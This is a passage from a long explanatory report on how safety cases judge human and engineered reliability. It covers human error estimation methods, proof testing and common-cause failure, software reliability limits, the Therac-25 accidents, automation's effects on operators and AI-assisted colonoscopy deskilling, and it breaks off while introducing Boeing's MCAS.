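An analyst can also leave out something important because the method has no number for it. In the Energy Institute's example, the valves had no labels, which makes it easier to close the wrong one, but the analyst adjusted only for stress. The Institute put mistakes into the example deliberately, and it criticises this omission in its commentary.

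In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked their advisory committee to work towards either a single method for the agency or guidance on which method to use when. The agency's staff eventually responded with IDHEAS, set out in NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021). It is a general framework for building methods for particular uses. One of these methods, IDHEAS-ECA, comes with software for calculating the error probability.

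THERP's tables list types of task, such as reading a display or operating a valve. IDHEAS starts from the mental work and teamwork a task requires: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating with other teams. In the cooling example, the crew might miss the alarm, misread the situation, choose the wrong response or start the wrong pump, or the control room might misunderstand a worker elsewhere in the plant. The analyst considers which of these could happen and which conditions make each more likely.

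IDHEAS also deals with time separately, without using a multiplier. The analyst estimates how much the time available and the time a crew needs might vary, then calculates the chance that the crew will run out of time. If crews need 28 minutes on average, most will meet a 55-minute deadline, but an unusually slow one might not.

### Limits on what a safety case can claim

An analyst who multiplies several small probabilities of human error can greatly underestimate the risk of an accident if the errors share a cause. Suppose an accident requires mistakes by three people, each of whom makes one once in 100 times. If the mistakes are independent, all three will happen together once in a million times. But overwork or a bad instruction could make all three people fail at once. If the chance of this is one in 1,000, the true probability of all three failing is also about one in 1,000, however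 carefully the analyst has studied each person's task.

Analysts therefore set a minimum value for the combined probability, called a human performance limiting value. ONR's reasons are that factors such as heavy workload or a poor safety culture can affect several actions at once, and that errors nobody predicted may become the main risk when the calculated probability is very low. ONR expects the company to analyse how one error could lead to another before applying the minimum, and to justify the value it uses.

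ONR's guide also covers claims of a probability below one in 100,000 for a human error, or for several errors combined in one accident sequence. ONR doesn't forbid such claims, but inspectors may want to check that the company has properly considered engineered alternatives, working conditions and dependence. ONR applies the same figure more strictly as its general limit on claims about common-cause failure in equipment. The last step in NRC's step-by-step guidance on SPAR-H also concerns a minimum value.

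The process industries are far more cautious about operators who respond to alarms. In 2012 the Energy Institute quoted guidance in the second part of IEC 61511 on how much a company could claim an operator's response reduced risk. The company could claim a factor of up to 10 without meeting the standard's full requirements, which meant assuming that the response would fail at least once in every ten demands. To claim more, it had to design the whole system to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator used. Even for a factor of 10, it had to describe the response, show that there was enough time for it and ensure that operators were trained for it.

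The factor of 10 limits what a company can claim without strong evidence, and doesn't mean that operators really miss one alarm in ten.

A company might try to avoid estimating human error by assuming that people always fail and showing that the plant is still safe enough. ONR has reservations about this too, because the company may have overlooked some of the errors people could make, and it would have no reason to look for practical ways to prevent them, which ALARP requires.

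### How well the methods predict

A review for the UK's Health and Safety Executive counted 72 methods of human reliability analysis and considered 17 of them potentially useful to the regulator. The Energy Institute said in 2012 that nobody had conclusively validated any of these that were publicly available. In 2021 NRC staff said more research was needed on validating the calculations of IDHEAS, a newer method, and on how several bad conditions combine.

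Even a reasonable error rate can give absurd results when applied to the wrong task. Boring and Gertman apply THERP's error rate for routine, repetitive tasks to a pianist playing the first movement of a Mozart concerto. The movement has 3,996 critical keystrokes, so a rate of 0.003 to 0.01 errors per keystroke predicts between 12 and 40 wrong notes, far more than concert pianists play.

The Energy Institute gives an industrial example using HEART, another widely used method. At a depot where trains were loaded with fuel, the danger was that a driver would move the railcars while a loading arm was still in place. HEART's base probability for a familiar, well-practised task is 0.0004. The analyst identified four conditions that made errors more likely and judged how strongly each applied. A shortage of time to correct a mistake, for example, can multiply the probability by up to 11. The analyst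 thought it applied at half strength, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. With all four conditions, the calculation is:

0.0004 × 6 × 4.6 × 1.2 × 1.048 = 0.014

The Energy Institute rounds this to 0.01. The depot made about 750 such movements a year, so the estimate implies seven or eight incidents a year. Two had occurred in five years, and an incident like this is hard to hide. The estimate was therefore nearly 20 times too high. Even the lower end of the analyst's uncertainty range implied more than two incidents a year.

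The base probability of 0.0004 would have been much closer to the depot's record, which works out at about 0.0005. This case alone is not a fair test of HEART, because the Energy Institute put deliberate mistakes into this example too. But it shows how a series of plausible judgements can produce a large error. In most safety cases, nobody has five years of incidents to compare with the estimate.

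Analysts may also disagree with each other. In the foreword to *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), the NRC acknowledged frequent criticisms that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods differ in their assumptions, which can change the results.

Researchers have tested both points by asking analysts to predict how operators would perform in a simulator. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester et al., 2014) summarises the largest such test, in which 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a burst steam generator tube in a simulator at Halden, Norway. More than a dozen teams of analysts, using different methods, made their predictions without seeing the results. One crew took too long to isolate the damaged generator in a simple version of the fault, compared with seven in a version with misleading indications.

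The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten, and many were too low for the actions that crews found hardest. No method was clearly the best. Analysts did better when they understood what would make the situation difficult for the crew, which supports ONR's insistence on studying the task before estimating the probability of failure.

In the Halden study, most methods were used by only one team, so the effect of the method was hard to separate from that of the analyst. In the later *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester and colleagues, 2016), at least two teams used each method to predict how four crews would perform in a US plant's simulator. Teams using the same method still reached substantially different estimates, partly because they had analysed the tasks differently.

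Both studies tested mainly difficult actions, because testing a few crews reveals very little about rare errors. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that no crew would fail. To show with the same confidence that crews fail no more than once in 1,000 times, researchers would need about 3,000 successful runs in a row. Estimates of very low human error probabilities therefore depend mostly on the method's tables and the analyst's judgement, even when the company has simulator results.

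Analysts can collect more data by narrowing the question. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American utilities, observed crews from six nuclear plants in simulators and gathered more than 1,000 data points. According to Boring and Gertman, the results supported a strong link between the time available and whether crews responded, but did not support the other factors the researchers had considered. ONR is still wary of companies that use curves relating time to reliability in place of a detailed task analysis, and warns that such curves have proved invalid in at least two cases.

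The estimates can still show that diagnosis is a bigger problem than pressing the right button, and the Energy Institute thinks such understanding is often more useful than the final number. But they are a poor basis for a close comparison. If an analyst estimates that operators fail once in 100 demands and a new machine fails once in 200, that difference is much smaller than the disagreement among analysts about the operators alone. The choice is much easier if people would fail once in 10 demands and equipment has been shown to fail once in 10,000.

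### Why the share of accidents due to human error is not a failure rate

People who argue for automation often say that human error causes most accidents. Boring and Gertman reproduce figures from a 1994 handbook in which human error was a root cause of 65% to 85% of incidents in commercial nuclear power, 80% to 90% in the chemical industry and 90% in shipping. These figures don't show how reliable people are, because they leave out how many opportunities people had to fail.

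In a hypothetical plant, people carry out a million safety-related tasks a year, and 90 of those tasks go wrong, each causing an incident. The automatic equipment has to act 1,000 times a year and fails ten times, causing ten more incidents. Human error causes 90% of the incidents, but people fail at only 0.009% of their tasks, while the equipment fails 1% of the times it has to act. If engineers made the equipment perfect, the share of incidents due to human error would rise to 100%, even if people made no more mistakes than before.

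The category of human error is also very broad. Boring and Gertman's list of human contributors to the 2011 Fukushima disaster includes the failure to design the plant to withstand such a large tsunami. The people who planned the plant made this mistake, and replacing its operators with machines wouldn't have corrected it. Designers of automatic systems can make similar mistakes.

The best-known estimate is that human error causes 94% of road crashes in the United States. It comes from Santokh Singh's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short paper from the US government's road safety agency. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and identified a "critical reason" for each, meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of cases.

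Singh explained that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not interpret it as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly designed bend, for example, investigators may assign the critical reason to the driver even though a better road would have prevented the crash. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 94% of crashes would disappear if machines did the driving. It also doesn't measure how often drivers make mistakes per mile, because the survey covered only crashes, not journeys on which a driver braked or swerved in time.

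## How the reliability of engineered protection is shown

Safety equipment may go for years without having to act, so engineers seldom measure its reliability by counting how often it worked when needed. For simple hardware, they can calculate reliability from how often the parts break and how long a broken part goes unnoticed. This doesn't work for software, which has no parts to break, so engineers have to test the program many times and examine how its developers produced it.

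### Failures that nobody notices

A safety device's failure can sometimes be detected when it happens. Many sensors send a small current even when they measure zero. If the wire breaks, the current stops, and a well-designed circuit shuts the plant down. The plant loses some production, but nobody is left unprotected.

Hidden failures are worse. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives the example of a circuit that receives steady pulses while all is well and acts when they stop. If a fault makes the circuit generate its own pulses, the circuit appears to be working but will never act. Staff can find such a failure only by making the equipment operate, which engineers call a proof test.

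Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur in a device at a constant rate of λ per hour. Staff test the device every T hours and immediately repair anything they find. The chance that the device is broken t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when failures are rare. This chance climbs steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. For a demand that comes at a random moment, the average is half the final value:

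probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

If the device fails once in a million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶) and staff test it once a year (T = 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 demands. Monthly tests would reduce this to 0.00037 without any change to the device.

The formula assumes that a proof test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until staff replace the device after ten years. The failures it finds contribute 0.9 × 0.0044, or about 0.0039. The other 10% can stay hidden for ten times as long, so they contribute 0.1 × 10 × 0.0044, or 0.0044. The total is 0.0083, nearly twice the original figure. This is why ONR wants companies to show that their tests fully cover every part of the system that delivers the safety function.

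### Why a second device helps less than it should

Reliability can be improved by installing two devices, or channels, either of which can shut the plant down. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken t hours after a test is (λt)², and the average over the year is (λT)² ÷ 3. This is more than the square of λT ÷ 2 because both channels are least reliable at the same time, just before the test. For two of the devices described above, the average is 0.000026, or about one failure in 39,000 demands.

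In practice, a single flood, wrong calibration or bad batch of parts can disable both channels. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that some fraction of failures, called the beta factor, affects all the channels at once. The table shows the effect of an illustrative beta factor of 5%.

| Arrangement | Channels fail separately | Channels fail from a shared cause | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
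| One channel | 0.0044 | – | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, no shared causes | 0.000026 | 0 | 0.000026 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 0.000023 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 |
| Three channels, 5% shared | 0.0000001 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |

With two channels, the shared cause accounts for about 90% of the total, although it causes only 5% of each channel's failures (the beta factor). Adding the third channel barely reduces the total. Doubling the beta factor to 10% would nearly double the total, so companies have to justify the beta factor they use as well as the failure rates.

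Staff could also test the second channel six months after the first, so that a fault affecting both would be found sooner. In the example, this cuts the total to about 0.00012. To make shared faults less likely, designers can use different kinds of equipment, such as one channel that measures temperature and another that measures pressure. ONR expects this kind of diversity when a company needs a probability of failure between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Without it, ONR normally limits claims to one in 10,000.

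### Faults that are there from the start

Software doesn't wear out, so a program that mishandles a certain combination of readings has had that fault since the developers finished it and will keep it until somebody changes the program.

A program can still be given a probability of failure. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the program itself may be entirely predictable, but its inputs come from the outside world in an order that nobody can predict, so its failures seem random. For example, a shutdown program might fail only when the temperature rises while one particular sensor is reporting an error. If this happens in one demand in 5,000, the program's probability of failure on demand is 0.0002.

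The formula for hardware doesn't work for software, because a program doesn't break at a particular moment. A yearly proof test doesn't help either, because a program that passed last year will pass the same test this year with the fault still in it. Installing a second copy does little good, since both copies may receive the same readings and make the same mistake. The beta factor for software faults is therefore close to 100%.

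### Testing without a failure

Engineers can still put the program through a large number of simulated demands. If its true probability of failure is p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. To support a claim that the probability is no worse than p, they want a program that only just missed the target to have had little chance of passing, say 1%. In general, for a confidence level C, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

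n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The program has to pass every test. The same arithmetic gave the figure of about 3,000 successful simulator runs for human crews, and it also applies to accident-free miles in a vehicle. Unlike a crew, a computer can do thousands of runs. At one test a minute, 46,050 tests take 32 days, or about 320 days if each test has to follow a fault for ten minutes.

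A confidence level of 99% means that a program worse than the target would have had less than a 1% chance of passing, not that there is a 99% chance that the program is good enough. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), another of its guides for inspectors, calls for a high confidence level, such as 99%, when a company uses these tests to substantiate its equipment. For the best estimates in probabilistic safety analysis, 50% may be enough.

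The tests support the claim only if they resemble real demands and include each kind about as often as it will occur. Suppose 1% of real demands come from slow leaks, the program fails on all of them, and the engineers forgot to include any in the tests. The program could pass all 46,050 tests and still fail once in 100 real demands, 100 times as often as claimed.

The tests also have to be independent of each other, so the system must start each one in the same state, with nothing left in its memory from the previous test. And the engineers must test the version that the plant will use. If a test reveals a fault and the developers correct it, the corrected program is a new one, and they can't simply count the old program's successes toward it.

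Finally, testing requires a way to recognise wrong answers. ONR warns that this can be difficult, and that much of the effort goes into specifying the tests and building the equipment to run them. In a common position on licensing safety-critical software, ONR and nuclear regulators from other countries note that companies may need plant simulation software to generate realistic readings, and would have to validate that software too.

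A company that can't assemble the whole system for testing may be able to test the components. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) developed a method for calculating a limit on the whole system's probability of failure from successful independent tests of its components.

### Reliability too high to test

The reliability of a shutdown system is easier to show by testing because the system rarely has to act. If demands come once in ten years, 46,050 tests represent about 460,000 years of operation. An airliner's flight controls, by contrast, work throughout every flight.

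Butler and Finelli considered a system with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so engineers who tested one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

The researchers also examined a possible short cut, which is to use a statistical model to extrapolate how a program's failure rate falls as developers find and correct faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one correction to less than 0.1% after six. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the airliner's target. Even if the trend held, the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

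Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered calculations based on a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice, as well as testing and models of improvement. They concluded that combining these would allow engineers to support stronger claims, but not strong enough to validate ultrahigh dependability.

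These researchers showed that nobody could demonstrate extreme software reliability with these methods, but they didn't rule out that such software could exist. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding of its four safety levels but includes the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

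Engineers also cannot easily get round the limit by combining two programs and multiplying their probabilities of failure, because teams who write programs separately can still make mistakes that cause both to fail on the same demand. The regulators' common position says that the pair's actual probability of failure could be anywhere between zero and that of the better system alone. It also rules out claiming one failure in 10,000 by combining four computer systems that each fail once in ten.

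This problem came up during the construction of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The shutdown protection was allowed to fail no more than once in ten million demands. ONR explains that the designers typically divided this target between a primary system allowed one failure in 1,000 demands and a secondary system allowed one in 10,000. The justification for multiplying the two figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

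### The two-legged approach

Tests alone can't establish how reliable safety software is, so ONR asks for two kinds of evidence, which it calls the two legs of the argument.

The first is production excellence. The company has to show that the developers worked to a high standard from the specification to the finished installation. This includes following recognised standards for safety software, managing quality and testing every function. People who had no part in specifying or designing the system should check it before it goes to the plant. If the company finds a weakness in the developers' work, it has to compensate for that specific weakness.

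The second leg is independent confidence-building. A team with no connection to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from those the supplier used. It may analyse the code without running it, to find errors such as a calculation that could divide by zero. For the most important systems, somebody also has to translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, in case the tools that produced it introduced an error. This leg often includes statistical testing.

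Any faults the independent team finds raise doubts about the developers as well as the program. If it finds many, ONR doesn't think it is enough to correct them. The company has to go back through the development process to look for similar errors, then repeat enough of the independent checks.

It makes sense to require independent checks as well as good working methods, because good methods don't guarantee a good program. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, warned that an organisation with the very best process can still produce seriously flawed software. Independent checks have limits too, since nobody can inspect or test everything.

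Adelard reviewed the two legs for ONR in 2021 and found the reasoning behind them surprisingly unclear. ONR's documents could mean that each leg shows on its own that the software is fit for purpose, so that together they give extra assurance. They could also mean that production excellence is the main argument and the independent team concentrates on the weak points in it. Or production excellence might show only that the developers worked well, leaving the independent checks to establish that the software is good enough.

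This affects what a company should do when it finds a gap, such as when the independent team can't get access to part of the code. The gap may be tolerable if production excellence already shows that the software is fit for purpose. But if the independent checks are supposed to show that, nothing else in the safety case makes up for the missing check.

Adelard also found that no established theory connects most of the techniques to a probability of failure. If analysing the code reveals 30 faults, correcting them presumably makes the program more reliable, but nobody can calculate by how much. Standards use experts' experience to recommend more techniques for more important systems, without recording the reasons or testing the recommendations. Adelard was concerned that this makes it hard to work out equivalent techniques for machine learning. For conventional software, experts can at least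 draw on systems they have assessed before.

The 2023 edition of ONR's guide made no technical changes and kept the wording that Adelard had questioned.

### The most that a company can claim

ONR responds to these uncertainties by limiting the reliability companies can claim. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best figure that can be justified with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system. It would consider a claim of fewer failures if software engineering improved enough. In their common position, the international regulators say they will treat claims better than this figure with "extreme caution".

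A company needs the strongest evidence on both legs to claim that level of reliability. ONR initially expects a claim of one in 100 for systems in its middle safety class and one in ten for those in the lowest, although a company with better evidence can claim a figure ten times better in either class. These figures mostly reflect how thoroughly people developed and checked the software, since ONR, like the nuclear standards, treats software reliability as mainly a matter for qualitative judgement.

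If a company offers no robust justification, ONR will generally accept only a probability of failure of about 0.3. By this reckoning, the system could fail in three demands out of ten. The crew in the earlier worked example had an estimated 0.051 chance of failing, so an unproven computer would get less credit than the people it was meant to replace. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because 0.051 is an analyst's estimate and 0.3 is a deliberately cautious limit.)

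When companies take the limit as a criticism of their equipment, they confuse how reliable a system is with how far a safety case should rely on it, as ONR explains in its guide on safety systems. The less is known about the system's reliability, the larger the margin between the two should be.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in 1982, is an early case of a manufacturer trusting software too much. The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, the patient would receive an enormous overdose.

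On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. An interlock physically blocks an action until a condition is met, like the one that stops a microwave oven from starting with its door open. AECL didn't reproduce all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software to keep patients safe. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses. At least three of them died as a result.

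In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed how the accidents happened. In two of them, both at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment even though the machine wasn't set up to deliver it.

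The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While an operator was setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

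Both faults had been in the software all along, but only an unusual sequence of events triggered them. AECL had left such faults out of its 1983 safety analysis, partly on the grounds that it had tested the software extensively and that software doesn't wear out. Yet the analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent justification. If that figure was per treatment, AECL would have needed more than a billion treatments without a failure to support it at 99% confidence. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, modified the machine and claimed to have made it at least 100,000 times safer, but the accidents continued.

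The Therac-20 had much the same software fault as the one behind the Tyler accidents. A physicist in Chicago found that when students entered settings in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. The hardware had been preventing overdoses, and nobody had realised that the software could cause them.

These accidents show that "engineered systems" is too broad a category for a general claim about reliability. They don't show whether people are safer than machines, because the software had replaced other equipment. They are also weak evidence against safety software in general, since AECL's development and checking fell far short of what ONR now asks for. But poorly engineered software led to fatal radiation overdoses again after the Therac-25, in Panama in 2001.

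### Why the assumption suits simple protection

The assumption that equipment is more reliable than an operator is reasonable for a simple temperature switch. Designers can specify the exact temperature above which the switch must shut the reactor down, so anyone can tell whether it has passed a test.

Engineers also know the main ways such a switch can fail, and roughly how often. ONR trusts simple hard-wired systems more than complex ones largely for this reason, and because it is easier to show that proof tests cover everything. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis is practical only if it has to include few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways.

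It also helps that a reactor has a safe state. Designers can arrange for the control rods to fall when the power fails, so that many breakdowns shut the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected. This still carries some risk, because, as ONR points out, frequent false alarms mean that operators have to restart the plant more often and may stop believing the alarms. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, because switching off its controls doesn't make it safe.

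These advantages can make an engineered system much more reliable than people. The two-channel system above would fail about once in 4,100 demands, compared with about once in 20 for the crew in the worked example. The tasks are different, so this is only a rough comparison. But the crew's failure rate is about 200 times higher, and even a tenfold error in estimating it would not change which is more reliable.

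Protection that uses a computer can still have these advantages. ONR sees no reason in principle why a microprocessor shouldn't do the switch's job, since a program that reads a temperature, compares it with a limit and sends a signal is easy to understand. Reliability is harder to show when the same processor also does several other jobs, because a fault in one function can then interfere with another.

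The processor should also have a long record of reliable use, but that record may not carry over to a new plant. Manufacturers sometimes change a chip's internal construction while keeping its functions the same, so a company has to check that the chip it is buying is the same one the record describes. The regulators' common position is stricter for software, where experience from another site counts only if the program performed the same functions there and received the same range of inputs.

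## What automation does to the people who remain

Dekker and Woods objected that automating a task changes the work left for people. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem on highly automated warships, where designers often exclude the operator "from the process, but not from the larger task". In one of their examples, machines take over two jobs in a team and a single operator monitors both. The team is smaller, but the operator now has the new job of monitoring, which people do badly.

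### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the work automation leaves to people can be harder than the original work. She wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic control was replacing operators who had adjusted flows and temperatures by hand. Many designers thought operators were unreliable and wanted to remove them. According to *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research letter for the NRC, designers saw people as the "weak link", so they automated whatever the technology allowed and left people to manage the rest.

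But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems. A designer's mistake lasts longer than an operator's slip because it stays in the equipment, like the counter in the Therac-25 that occasionally caused a safety check to be skipped. Bainbridge had no figures on how common such mistakes were. She explained that people who had collected data were reluctant to publish it, partly because experts may disagree about where an error came from.

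Designers also leave operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them. They tend to be the difficult ones, and operators no longer do the easy work that kept them familiar with the plant.

Skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a flow with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only monitoring an automated system, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, when the work takes more skill than usual. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on skills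 operators had learned before automation, and that the next generation would not have them.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before taking control of it. People who controlled a process by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a failed machine doesn't have that time.

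Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automatic system is close to impossible for a person. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller may keep the level steady by adding water, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller can't keep up.

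A computer that makes complicated decisions quickly is even harder to monitor. The operator can't check each decision, only whether the results seem acceptable. And the company may have installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Even good training has limits, because instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

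Most of this is argument, supported by a handful of studies, and the claim about vigilance is too strong. Experiments generally show that people miss more signals as time passes, not that they stop noticing them, and control room operators usually have more to do than watch a single dial. The problems also vary between plants. An operator who only has to press a shutdown button when a circuit fails must notice the failure but needs little manual skill. Taking over a process that a computer has been adjusting for hours is much harder.

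Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection, whatever it cost, against failures that develop within seconds. Her example was a pressurised water reactor. If such protection wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

### Performance when the automation fails

Psychologists have tested part of this argument by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail. The expected result is that people with more automation perform better while it works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

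They had looked for this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Automation can collect information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, for instance, a machine might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the later steps or gave the person less say. They ranked the versions of the system in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the rankings matched perfectly, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

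| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average match with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where the more automated version chose actions and the less automated one only provided information. In those experiments, the scores were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a failure. People who still had to choose actions themselves seem to have kept a better grasp of what was happening. But this result comes from at most six experiments.

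The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge on the direction of the effect, but its scores only rank the results and don't measure the differences between them, so analysts cannot convert −0.34 into a human error probability. Most of the experiments used students, and none included automation failures in the training beforehand, whereas licensed reactor operators regularly practise for faults in simulators.

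Jamieson and Skraaning first argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple experiments may be a poor guide to them. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they therefore tested whether more automation made licensed crews less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. The crews followed realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, with different amounts of computer help. Their awareness improved with more automation, and their handling of failures didn't get measurably worse.

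Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their prediction. The failure was a valve that didn't close, while the computer that guided the crews through the procedures kept working, so it isn't surprising that the computer didn't make them worse at dealing with the valve. The measure of awareness covered whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The crews also reported feeling more out of touch when more was automated, and there may have been too few crews to reveal a difference in performance.

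The reply is convincing about the valve, so the best experiment with real operators doesn't settle the main question. But the reply doesn't show that the lumberjack effect occurs in a nuclear control room either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that more research is needed.

### Detecting growths without the software

The best-known recent evidence on fading skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on some days.

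The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

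| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, all together | 1,382 | 24.0% |

Even with the software on, the centres found adenomas no more often than before it was introduced. The rate was lower, but after adjustment the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the centres had compared only the days with and without the software after its introduction, they would have concluded that it helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that something similar may have exaggerated the software's benefits in randomised trials, if the doctors in the comparison group had also got used to having it.

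However, the software may not have caused the fall. All four centres introduced it, so there was no similar centre without it for comparison. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could mean that these centres had just had an unusually good three months. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

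Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience to forget how to spot a growth. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less motivated or focused without the software, which is more like a change of habit than a loss of skill. The effect on patients would be the same, but a doctor could probably correct a bad habit faster than they could relearn a skill.

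van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably does one part. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials.

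The effect hasn't appeared everywhere. One centre that installed detection software in half of its examination rooms found no loss of skill between 2021 and 2023. Doctors with good detection rates improved both with and without the software, while those with low rates didn't clearly improve. The study covered only that centre and, again, was not a randomised trial. It is reasonable for hospitals to check whether their doctors have lost skills, but it is too early to assume that they have.

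### Unacknowledged reliance on pilots

Doctors using the software knew it was there, but many pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX didn't know that their aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, because Boeing hadn't described it in their manual. When the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

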